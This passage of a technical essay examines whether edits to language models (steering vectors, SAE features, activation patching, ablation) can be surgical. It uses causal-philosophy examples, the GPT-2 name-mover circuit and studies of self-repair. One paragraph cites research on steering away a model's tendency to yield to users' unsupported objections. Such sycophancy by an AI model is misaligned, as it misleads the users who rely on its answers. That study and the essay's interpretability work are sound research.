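$$s = w \cdot h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n.$$

Changing $s$ always changes at least one of the $h$'s, just as folding a leaf moves some of its cells. This kind of fat-handedness is harmless. An engineer should worry about what else the edit changes at the same level, and that part of horizontal surgicality is worth keeping. But the limit of one target per level is too strict for editing. A steering vector typically changes most of the numbers in the stream at once, which is fine as long as the protected behaviors don't change.

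### Ambiguous manipulations

Sometimes the trouble lies in the variable itself. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who find that high total cholesterol goes with heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. Total cholesterol has two components, and in the example LDL causes heart disease while HDL prevents it. The invented risks are:

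| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

A patient with high LDL and high HDL has a risk of 0.3. Lowering total cholesterol to medium cuts the risk to 0.1 if the drug lowers LDL, but raises it to 0.8 if the drug lowers HDL. Setting total cholesterol to medium is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, because it sets a coarse variable that can take the same value in several ways with different effects. Observing the population doesn't resolve the ambiguity. With the population shares that Spirtes and Scheines assume, people with medium total cholesterol have an average risk of about 0.61, which neither drug would produce. A randomized trial of one drug would measure that drug's effect clearly, but its data wouldn't show that the other drug has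 the opposite effect.

Whether setting total cholesterol has an ambiguous effect depends on the outcome. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol and is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8, so total cholesterol has a definite effect on heart disease however it is set. Its effect on another disease, which depends only on HDL, remains indefinite.

Dong distinguishes ambiguity from fat-handedness. If a manipulation is fat-handed, the researcher can keep the variable and correct for the other causal path, or look for a more precise manipulation. Neither remedy works for an ambiguous variable such as total cholesterol, because even an ideal manipulation of the total leaves the proportions of LDL and HDL unspecified. The usual solution is to study LDL and HDL separately. Dong adds that a variable can also be heterogeneous because the same value has different effects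 in different contexts. Biodiversity may stabilize one ecosystem but not another in which the species interact differently. Coarse variables are still useful when this variation is small enough, since they are easier to measure and support more general claims.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Both problems arise inside networks, and both depend on what counts as a variable there. Researchers usually call the candidates features, but the word has no settled meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists uses that include single neurons, directions in activation space and the nodes of a circuit. Single neurons are often poor candidates because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Directions look better because, under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to one. In the hypothesis's idealized form, concepts that don't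 interfere logically have orthogonal directions, so an engineer could steer one without affecting the others.

A layer with $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually orthogonal directions. If a model represents more features than that in the layer, their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) gives the standard measure of this overlap, called interference. Two features with directions $w_i$ and $w_j$ interfere when $w_i \cdot w_j \neq 0$. Some interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features are then seldom present together.

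A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to separate the overlapping features. It takes the activation vector $h$, converts it into a much longer list of numbers $f_i(h)$, most of them zero, and rebuilds $h$ from a fixed direction $w_i$ for each:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\,w_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(h)|.$$

The first term of the loss rewards accurate rebuilding. The second, which Anthropic used in its early SAEs, penalizes using many features at once. Each position in the long list is a "feature" in another sense, and researchers hope it corresponds to one concept. Steering feature $i$ means adding a multiple of $w_i$ to the stream.

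A single SAE latent may not represent a single feature. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features, some of them correlated. When the SAE was allowed too few active latents per input, it mixed correlated features together, even if their true directions were perfectly orthogonal. Turning up one of these mixed latents turns up every feature in it.

### Two dimensions, three behaviors

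Even an engineer who knows every direction exactly may be unable to make a surgical edit. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and each behavior depends linearly on it through a readout vector. Behavior A has readout $a = (1, 0)$ and behavior B has readout $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, so adding a vector $v$ to the stream changes A by $a \cdot v$ and B by $b \cdot v$.

The obvious way to raise A is to push along its own readout. A push of $(1, 0)$ raises A by 1, but it also raises B by 0.6. A push of $(0.8, -0.6)$ does better. It raises A by 0.8 and changes B by

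$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times (-0.6) = 0.$$

In the terms used for cholesterol, "raise A by 0.8" is an ambiguous manipulation, because any push of the form $(0.8, t)$ achieves it and the effect on B depends on $t$. This ambiguity would mislead a scientist who tried one value of $t$ and took the result for the effect of A, but it lets an engineer choose a $t$ that protects B. Protecting B requires a longer push, since raising A by 1 then takes a push of length 1.25 instead of 1.

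Now add a third behavior, C, with the readout $c = (-0.8, 0.6)$. The push that spared B lowers C by 1, more than it raises A. An engineer could protect C instead by pushing along $(0.6, 0.8)$, which raises A by 0.6 but raises B by 1. No push protects both, because

$$a = 0.6\,b - 0.8\,c,$$

so the change in A is always 0.6 times the change in B minus 0.8 times the change in C. If neither of those moves, A can't move. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) uses the same kind of case, three independent concepts in two dimensions, as a counterexample to the idea that concepts can always be steered separately.

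The general condition follows from the same reasoning. Let $r_0$ be the readout of the target and $r_1, \dots, r_k$ the readouts of the protected behaviors. A vector that changes the target and leaves every protected behavior exactly as it was exists if and only if

$$r_0 \notin \mathrm{span}(r_1, \dots, r_k),$$

where the span is the set of all weighted sums of the protected readouts. If $r_0 = \sum_i c_i r_i$, then a push with no effect on the protected behaviors has no effect on the target either. If $r_0$ lies outside the span, let $p$ be what remains of it after removing its projection onto the span. Then $p$ is orthogonal to every protected readout, and the shortest push that changes the target by $d$ is

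$$v = \frac{d}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,p, \qquad \lVert v \rVert = \frac{|d|}{\lVert p \rVert}.$$

When the target's readout lies barely outside the span, $p$ is very small and the push must be very large. Methods that edit facts stored in a model's weights use a similar projection.

Superposition makes the condition hard to satisfy. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, 4,096 linearly independent protected readouts span the whole space and rule out every exact edit, and far fewer are enough if the target happens to be a combination of them. But an engineer rarely needs to protect everything a model can do, and a surgical edit only has to stay within tolerances. When $r_0 = \sum_i c_i r_i$, the most the target can change is

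$$|\Delta_0| \le \sum_i |c_i|\,\varepsilon_i.$$

In the example, if B and C may each drift by 0.1, A can move by up to 0.14. To move A by 1, an engineer would need to loosen the tolerances about sevenfold.

All of this assumes that the engineer knows the readouts, but researchers usually have to estimate them. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a preliminary test of a related remedy. It estimated one direction for yielding to a user's unsupported objections and another for changing an answer in response to good evidence, then tested steering with the two directions orthogonalized. This is sensible, but the direction in which activations move when a behavior occurs may not be the readout the behavior depends on, so orthogonalizing two such directions doesn't guarantee a zero cross-effect.

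### What nonlinearity changes

Real behaviors depend on the stream nonlinearly. Near a given activation $h$, the effect of a push on behavior $i$ is

$$\Delta_i \approx g_i(h) \cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v^{\top} H_i(h)\,v,$$

where $g_i(h)$, the gradient, takes the place of the readout and $H_i(h)$ measures how the gradient changes along the way. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses the first term to explain why a feature's direction should disturb more of the model when it overlaps with the gradients of many later features. The span condition still applies to small pushes on a single input. Across inputs the gradients differ, so a fixed steering vector has to avoid the protected gradients on all of them. Larger pushes bring in the second term, and *RealControlBench* (2026) accordingly presents its theory of steering as local, with an approximation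 that gets worse as the dose rises.

Nonlinearity can also help. Suppose B and C only respond above a threshold:

$$B = \max(0,\ b \cdot h - 1), \qquad C = \max(0,\ c \cdot h - 1).$$

When the stream starts at $h = (0, 0)$, B and C are both zero. A push of $(1, 0)$ then raises A by 1 and leaves B and C at zero, which was impossible in the linear version. A push three times as strong raises B to 0.8. If the stream instead starts at $(0, 2)$, where B and C are already active, the original push raises B by 0.6 and lowers C by 0.2. So a vector that is surgical on one prompt can stop being surgical on a different prompt or at a higher strength.

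*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes this filtering as the standard picture of superposition. When features are sparse and only weakly correlated, their overlaps act as noise that a nonlinearity removes. When features tend to occur together, the overlaps can instead reinforce the signal. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) therefore measures interference from both the angles between features and the statistics of their activity. Angles alone would give an overlap the same weight whether the two features always occur together or never do. But steering adds a feature where the model would not have produced it, so an engineer can't rely on the natural statistics to prevent two features from being active together.

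Steering in a straight line may also produce activations that no input would produce. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight-line steering with a method that follows the curved surface on which a model's activations lie. Geiger and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which the activations have the same value along a direction on every input. Patching that value from one run to another does nothing, but steering along the direction can still change the output. An engineer may therefore find a direction that controls the output but that the network never uses by itself. Activation patches can also work through dormant pathways. Geiger and colleagues conclude that an engineer may learn from such a control how to direct a network's reasoning without learning how the network reasons.

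### Coffee features in Llama 3.1

Anthropic reported that SAEs found interpretable features in Claude 3.0 Sonnet, and that turning them up or down changed the model's output accordingly. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce this on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used 32 existing SAEs, one for the residual stream after each layer, each with 32,768 features. A language model had labeled the features based on texts that activated them. Ronge and colleagues steered with one feature at a time, varied the coefficient on its direction, and compared each continuation with the unsteered model's.

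The basic results held up. A layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more active the closer a sentence came to the topic. The model normally completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it named coffee when steered with this feature at a coefficient of 2. At −2, it left coffee out of a sentence about a Swedish breakfast that would naturally have ended with it. Steering also worked with more abstract features. With a feature for hypothetical phrases such as "would have", the model filled an explanation of photosynthesis with conditionals.

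Other results depended heavily on the layer and strength of the steering. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it did little. The right strength varied from feature to feature. A tennis feature changed the model's favorite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at 5 but hot tea at 6, and at 8 the grammar began to break down. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin at every reported strength. Anthropic had found that coefficients from −5 to 5 left scores on a general knowledge test largely intact, but Ronge and colleagues point out that a feature with no effect would also leave the scores intact.

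Whether a feature activated also depended on context. A feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison". A feature in layer 29, labeled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed this feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

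They also tried to tell similar features apart. Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee, including one about cafés and one about coffee's cultural significance. For each feature, they chose ten terms that fit its label better than the other four labels, then measured how strongly all five features responded. If the labels distinguished the features well, each list should have activated its own feature most strongly. In their table of normalized responses, two of the five lists did. Across the whole model, more than 150 features had labels that mention coffee. Three of these, in layers 6, 19 and 29, had exactly the same label but differed in both their activity and their effects when steered.

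These are chosen examples, and the paper doesn't estimate how common such failures are. Ronge and colleagues argue that a few easily found failures are enough to raise concern about a method meant for safety-critical use, which seems fair. Some of the oddities may be accidents of sampling, though. The researchers generated text with a fixed random seed and some randomness in the choice of words, so a slight shift in probabilities could turn baseball into soccer without revealing much about the tennis feature. They also didn't measure protected behaviors. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls for measuring these, as well as how the target responds over a range of strengths and any general loss of ability. The experiments show that steering a feature is sensitive to the settings, but they can't show whether any of these edits was surgical.

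### Is a feature a well-defined cause?

An intervention on "the coffee feature" is well defined if the phrase refers to a vector, but ambiguous if it refers to a concept. Adding twice the direction of feature 9463 after layer 18 is a completely specified operation with a definite result for each prompt, whatever the feature is called. Researchers can define a medical treatment in the same way, by how they administer it. "Make the model think more about coffee" is ambiguous in the way that total cholesterol is, because there are five ways to do it at layer 18 alone.

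On this view, several of the failures that Ronge and colleagues report come from mislabeled features. The coffin feature consistently causes words that begin with "coff". Its label is wrong because it came from texts on which the feature was active, and activity is a weak guide to effects. Ronge and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a low-compute estimate of a feature's effect on the output predicted the result of ablating the feature much better than its activation did. They recommend that researchers first ask what manipulating a feature does to the output, and only then what the feature represents.

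But an engineer needs more than a well-defined operation. If engineers had to look up a vector's effect separately for every prompt and strength, the effect would be well defined but almost useless. Dong makes a similar point in arguing against restricting causes to treatments. Researchers want to know what obesity does because the answer carries over to diets and exercise programs that nobody has tried yet. Likewise, an engineer who amplifies a coffee feature wants a result that carries over to new prompts.

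The best argument that features are causes in this stronger sense starts with the interventions that worked. The layer-18 feature responds to one topic in three languages, and pushing it in opposite directions had opposite effects. Geiger and colleagues argue that if researchers know which components store a concept, they can control behavior by intervening on those components. A defender of this view can also accept that features are coarse. When Anthropic trained larger SAEs, a single San Francisco feature split into two and then into eleven, so the number of features depends partly on the size of the SAE. The splitting doesn't matter if the finer features all have the same effect on the behavior in question, just as the two kinds of cholesterol have the same effect in the second version of Spirtes and Scheines's example. The coarse feature then has a definite effect on that behavior, even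 if its effects on other behaviors remain indefinite.

This defense seems right in principle, but it has to be shown to hold for each feature and each behavior separately. An experiment could change a feature by the same amount in many contexts, and through different combinations of its finer parts, and check whether the behavior responds in the same way each time. The drinks feature would be a poor candidate because it doesn't respond to "coffee" but does respond to "cup of poison". The layer-18 coffee feature is a much better one, though a handful of prompts can't establish how far its effect extends.

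## Whether a component's effect survives changes elsewhere in the network

A result that holds on new prompts may not hold in an edited model. Engineers usually measure a component's effect with the rest of the network intact, then use that measurement to plan an edit that changes the network. For example, replacing one attention head's output might raise a logit difference by 0.5 in the intact network, but the same replacement may no longer add 0.5 if the engineer also changes a head in an earlier layer.

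### Invariance and its degrees

The question is about invariance, the property of a causal relation that it continues to hold when something changes the cause, or conditions elsewhere. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, explains the idea with an equation for the height of a plant:

$$Y = a_1X_1 + a_2X_2 + U.$$

Here $X_1$ is the amount of water, $X_2$ is the amount of fertilizer, and $U$ stands for everything else. If the equation describes causes, then an intervention that adds one unit of water raises the height by $a_1$ without changing the equation's form or coefficients. By contrast, the generalization that all the coins in Woodward's pocket are dimes holds when the weather changes but fails when someone adds a penny, because putting a penny in the pocket doesn't turn it into a dime. A causal relation therefore has to hold under interventions on the things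 it describes, not just under irrelevant changes.

Woodward adds that it should be possible to change each coefficient separately. For example, something might interfere with how the plant uses water without changing its response to fertilizer. He calls this coefficient invariance and treats it as a form of modularity.

Invariance is relative to a range of changes. The plant equation may hold for modest changes in water and fertilizer but break down if someone heats the plant to 1000°C. One relation is more invariant than another if it holds under every change the other survives and some others too. For Woodward, a relation can explain things within its range even if nobody knows where the range ends. Similarly, an editor doesn't need to know whether a relation survives changes that nobody will make, but the range has to include the edit itself.

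An activation edit leaves every other function in the network unchanged, but a summary such as "this head adds 0.5" may still be wrong after the edit. That number depends on the head's output and the state of everything that later combines with that output.

### What single-site patching misses

Researchers usually patch one component, or site, at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) explains why such experiments generally can't test whether an effect survives changes elsewhere in the network. Suppose head A's output feeds into head B, and the numbers $a$ and $b$ summarize their outputs. B computes $b = a + 1$. On the normal run, $a = 1$, so $b = 2$.

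If an experimenter patches A, B recomputes its output, and the pair $(a, b)$ moves along the line $b = a + 1$. If the experimenter patches B instead, A keeps its normal value, and the pair moves along the line $a = 1$. No single-site patch reaches a point off these two lines. Now consider two hypotheses about how the outputs combine to produce a logit difference $Y$:

$$Y_1 = a + b, \qquad Y_2 = a + b + (a-1)(b-a-1).$$

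The extra term in $Y_2$ is an interaction, and it is zero on both lines, since one of its factors is zero on each.

| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | $Y_1$ | $Y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Patch B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Patch A, hold B at its normal output | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Patch both | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

$Y_1$ and $Y_2$ predict the same result for every experiment that changes only one site. For example, both predict that moving B from 2 to 5 in the otherwise intact network adds 3. But once A is at 3, the same change to B adds 3 under $Y_1$ and 9 under $Y_2$.

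Cartwright's *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality* proves that in a linear deterministic system, a true equation is causally correct exactly when it is invariant in all its independent variables, singly or in any combination. The table shows why the combinations matter when a readout contains a product, because both hypotheses pass every test on one head at a time.

Single-site patching leaves more undetermined as the number of sites grows. A cubic polynomial in two variables has 10 coefficients, and single-site patching can fix at most 7 independent combinations of them, leaving 30% undetermined. With five sites, it can fix at most 16 of 56, leaving 71.4% undetermined. These figures assume that each site's output is a straight-line function of the site before it. Kadu and colleagues prove that if the connection runs through a normalization step, only polynomial interactions of degree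 5 or higher can go undetected by single-site patching, and if it runs through a softmax, none can.

Real transformers contain both operations, so single-site patching is rarely blind in this strict sense. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small (an early OpenAI model) and two Qwen models, it could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic hypotheses. But the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the interaction that single-site patching would tend to miss was more than ten times larger, in mean square, on states reached by patching both sites.

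### The four-point test

The remedy is to run the two missing experiments. Write $Y(u, v)$ for the logit difference when the experimenter sets A's output to $u$ and B's to $v$, with 0 standing for a head's normal output. The test computes

$$T(u,v) = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0).$$

This is B's effect after A has changed minus B's effect in the intact network. In the example, it equals $8 - 5 - 6 + 3 = 0$ under the first hypothesis and $10 - 1 - 6 + 3 = 6$ under the second.

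Kadu and colleagues applied the test to a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences such as the one about John and Mary. In this circuit, Name Mover heads copy the right name to the output, and earlier S-Inhibition heads make them attend less to the repeated name. The researchers paired four S-Inhibition heads with three Name Movers and tried 256 combinations of outputs for each pair and prompt. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by 0.00709 logits (root mean square), or 2.62% of that effect's typical size. Some individual combinations had larger discrepancies, and the largest in each run had a median of 17.4%.

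They then registered two criteria in advance and repeated the experiment on 24 new prompts from 8 sentence templates. In every template, the median discrepancy was below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effects. The 1% criterion is less strict than it sounds, because the range in the first experiment was about 6.5 times the typical effect.

Kadu and colleagues do not claim that the heads in the circuit interact more than control heads do, because that comparison remains unresolved. The controls were four early heads with no known role in the task, and most of their interactions were too small to distinguish clearly from rounding error. Since the registered plan required every criterion to pass, Kadu and colleagues describe the whole result as exploratory.

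A more important limit for editing is that the test forced both heads' outputs, so it only covers how the rest of the model combines them. Ablating an S-Inhibition head will also change what the Name Movers output, and the 2.62% doesn't include that change.

The additivity doesn't extend to every component either. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied the interaction between a component and everything that bypasses it, including the residual stream. They compared two ways of patching between a clean prompt and a corrupted one. An experimenter can put the corrupted activation into the clean run or the clean activation into the corrupted run. If the component's effect didn't depend on its surroundings, both would give the same answer. The difference between the answers is

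$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B,$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in what bypasses it, and $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the computation downstream. The interaction vanishes if that computation is linear over the range in question, and it tends to grow as the prompts become less alike.

The two methods ranked the heads of GPT-2 small very similarly on the John-and-Mary task when the second prompt only swapped the names, with a correlation of 0.919. The correlation fell to 0.509 when the second prompt differed more, and in GPT-2 medium it was as low as 0.15. A head's measured importance can therefore depend heavily on which prompt the rest of the network is processing.

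### Self-repair

Ablation experiments are less encouraging about invariance. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers while a language model recalled facts, and found that another layer compensated. Such compensation by other components within the same run is called self-repair. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. During self-repair, later components respond to a different input without the model learning anything.

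In GPT-2 small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the three main Name Mover heads lowered the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so two edits that look harmless when tested separately can do real damage when combined.

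An engineer also cannot always find the backups beforehand. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of each component in the intact network may fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. They instead measure each head's ablation effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. However, the engineer must already know which heads are the main ones.

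Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attributed self-repair, in which a network compensates for an ablated component, partly to normalization, which rescales the residual stream, and partly to a few late neurons that normally oppose the missing component. They thought a single explanation unlikely. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one, and that the compensating components were already doing the same thing before the ablation.

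Ahmad and colleagues asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the answer. Instead of deleting these core neurons, the researchers moved them gradually from their value on one statement to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 at the normal value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the opposite value. They then measured how much a later unit contributed to the right answer:

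$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda.$$

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units and found a reliable slope $\gamma$ for 68, of which 52 had a negative slope. They call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core signal weakens. One neuron's contribution to the right answer in Gemma-2-9B rose from −2.1 to +3.9 as the dose fell. Lines fitted to three doses predicted a unit's response at intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of its range.

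If this is right, self-repair is only a partial failure of invariance in Woodward's sense. The size of a counterweight's contribution changes, but the rule relating it to the core signal holds within the tested range, so an editor who knew $\gamma$ could predict some of the compensation. In the John-and-Mary circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also followed the rule, all as counterweights. But the main evidence comes from one true-or-false task and a single answer token, which is a narrow base for a general theory of self-repair.

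Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found several sources of repair on the John-and-Mary task and split them exactly:

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

$D$ is the contribution the damaged heads lose, and $H$ is the loss that reaches the output. $R$ comes from copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict, and lower it less when support for that name weakens. $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ comes from the final normalization. Ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL produced a total repair of 0.97 logits, with 0.32 from $R$ and 0.51 from $B$.

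The amount of repair depended strongly on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared models from the Pythia family, which share the same training data in the same order, after damage of 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million weights recovered fully and ended up about 0.05 logits better than before, while the model with 12 billion weights was still about 0.38 logits worse. Much of the difference arises because the small model's copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits on a normal run. The large model's subtract only 0.2, so weakening their suppression restores less.

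Weight edits show a similar pattern. When the researchers reduced the heads' weights to 4-bit precision, the share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 0.55 in the smallest model to 0.91 in the largest, though not steadily with model size. An edit that has almost no effect in a small test model could therefore do considerable harm in a larger one.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports results that seem to point the other way. In each of several models, five induction heads, which help a model continue text that appeared earlier in the prompt, were ablated. This removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the models' gain from repetition, and GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large were among the least affected, at 4.7% and 3.6%. But five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, and the experiment didn't equalize the damage as Gupta and colleagues did. I would therefore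 put more weight on their comparison when judging how repair changes with size, at least on the one task they tested.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem from research on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts singing at once, but permanently destroying it causes only a temporary loss. The sudden intervention also disturbs circuits downstream, so it makes the region look more necessary than it is. In a language model, by contrast, self-repair happens within the run and tends to make a component look less important. A permanent weight edit also gives the model no recovery period unless someone trains it further. In both cases, the measured effect includes the response of the rest of the system.

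### When patching and ablation disagree

Even without self-repair, patching and ablation can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Khemais (2026) constructs a family of examples in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*. In the smallest, two heads add their contributions, and the model outputs "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative.

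| | Prompt P | Prompt Q |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Head 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Total | 2 | −1 |
| Answer | yes | no |

Patching head 1 from P into Q changes the total on Q to $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, which flips the answer to "yes". Ablating head 1 on Q changes the total to −0.5, so the answer stays "no". Patching or ablating head 2 gives the same results.

Head 2 contributes −0.5 throughout, so no head is compensating for another here. The two methods disagree because they measure different quantities. Patching measures the difference between a head's contributions on the two prompts, $1 - (-0.5) = 1.5$. Ablation removes the head's contribution on the current prompt, which changes the total by 0.5. Ablation can also show the larger effect. A head that contributed 3 on both prompts would have no effect under patching, but ablating it would lower the total by 3.

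Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects such cases with a familiar problem in philosophy. If several causes are each sufficient for an effect, removing any one of them doesn't change the effect, so an experimenter who removes them one at a time will miss them all. Mueller also warns against assuming that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder didn't cause the hiker's survival. Similarly, an early head can affect a later head, and the later head can affect the output, without the early head affecting the output.

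Replacing more components can do less damage than replacing fewer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small with outputs from another prompt, and the logit difference fell by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads in the known circuit made it fall by more.

The right way to measure a head's effect depends on how the result will be used. If an engineer plans to delete the head, the right test is to ablate it and let the rest of the network respond. The measured effect should include self-repair, because self-repair will also happen in the edited model. A researcher who wants to know what the head contributes by itself needs a different experiment, such as one that holds the backups at their normal outputs. Neither experiment shows how the head will behave after a second edit, so the engineer has to test the two edits together.

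### Activations outside the normal range

An ablation can also push a network into a state that no prompt would produce. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, warns that patching can do this and that zero ablation does so by construction. Mueller makes an exception for units that are normally zero, such as the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

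Ahmad and colleagues' doses make the problem easy to see. Let $m$ be the midpoint between a neuron's values on the two matched prompts, and let $\Delta$ be its value on the opposite prompt minus its value on the current one. Setting the neuron to $v$ gives it the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

Suppose that the neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one, so $m = 4$. On the true statement, $\Delta = -2$, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −4, far beyond the −1 that corresponds to a false statement. On the false statement, $\Delta = 2$, and the dose is +4. On both prompts, zeroing the neuron produces a far stronger signal for "false" than the false statement did, instead of removing the neuron's signal.

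Setting the neuron to its average over many prompts usually gives a smaller dose than zeroing it, because the average over a balanced set of prompts lies near the midpoint. But the formula divides by $\Delta$, so even a small distance from the midpoint becomes a large dose when the neuron barely distinguishes the two prompts. The straight-line rule for counterweights is only reliable for doses between −1 and 1, and the response levels off below −1. A researcher who zeroed the neuron above therefore couldn't rely on the line extended to −4 to predict the response. The same caution applies to strong steering.

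This can also distort comparisons between experiments. Kadu and colleagues at first let single-site patches go outside the range of values that the heads took on other prompts, but kept joint patches within it. In 105 of the 185 runs, joint patching appeared to miss some interaction that single-site patching could detect. When they gave both methods the same range, the number fell to 9.

Some unnatural states are still useful for testing, however. Patching two heads with activations from different prompts can produce a combination that never occurs naturally, and the four-point test relies on such combinations. An engineer needs to test the states that occur in the edited network, which may differ from those in the original. If the edit permanently sets a neuron to zero, every later layer will receive zero from it, so zero ablation is the right test even if that value was unusual in the original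 network.

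## How much modularity a given edit needs

No edit leaves everything else in a network exactly as it was, so an engineer has to decide how much separation is enough. That depends on the network, the edit, the behaviors to protect, the inputs the model will receive, and the drift the engineer can accept. As before, $\Delta_0$ and $\Delta_i$ are the changes that edit $e$ causes in the target and in protected behavior $i$, but now on a particular input $x$ from a distribution $D$. The network is modular enough for the edit if

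$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\Delta_0(e,x)\big] \ge \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big|\Delta_i(e,x)\big| \le \varepsilon_i \ \text{ for every protected behavior } i.$$

This is looser than the definition of a surgical edit only in that the target has to move by at least $\delta$. An engineer who worries about overshooting can add an upper limit. Without the bars around $\Delta_i$, an edit that made half of the replies one point ruder and the other half one point politer would have no average effect on politeness.

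A network is modular enough for a target behavior, rather than for one particular edit, if at least one edit in a stated family passes. The family might be all steering vectors at a certain layer.

Whether a simplified network appears to match the original can depend heavily on the test conditions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* compares a small network that reads handwritten digits with a simplified version that keeps 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The experiment replaced some of the units' values with their values from another image, made the matching change in the simplified network, and checked whether the two still gave the same answer. They did in 98.4% of trials when each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, but in only 55.9% when the chance was 50%.

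### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon gave the classic account of partial separation in 1962, using the example of a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate fairly well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If temperatures start out uneven, they even out within each room in a few hours, but the rooms may still differ from one another. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

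Let $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ per degree of temperature difference. In a table of these rates with the cubicles listed room by room, the large rates form blocks along the diagonal, and every rate outside the blocks is smaller than some $\varepsilon$. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only in aggregate, for example through the average temperature of the room next door. Requiring a smaller $\varepsilon$ means fewer systems qualify.

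The difference between the short run and the long run also matters for language models, because each token a model generates becomes part of its input. An edit may barely shift the next-token probabilities and still change a long reply, if a different word near the beginning changes the rest. Measuring the logit difference at one token can't reveal this effect.

Simon also found an exception to near-decomposability. In an economy, the price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other commodities, but consumption is strongly linked to most industries, so he had to adjust his definition. Grammar may be the closest equivalent in a language model. Nearly every written behavior depends on it, so an edit that damages grammar will have side effects on almost everything the model writes.

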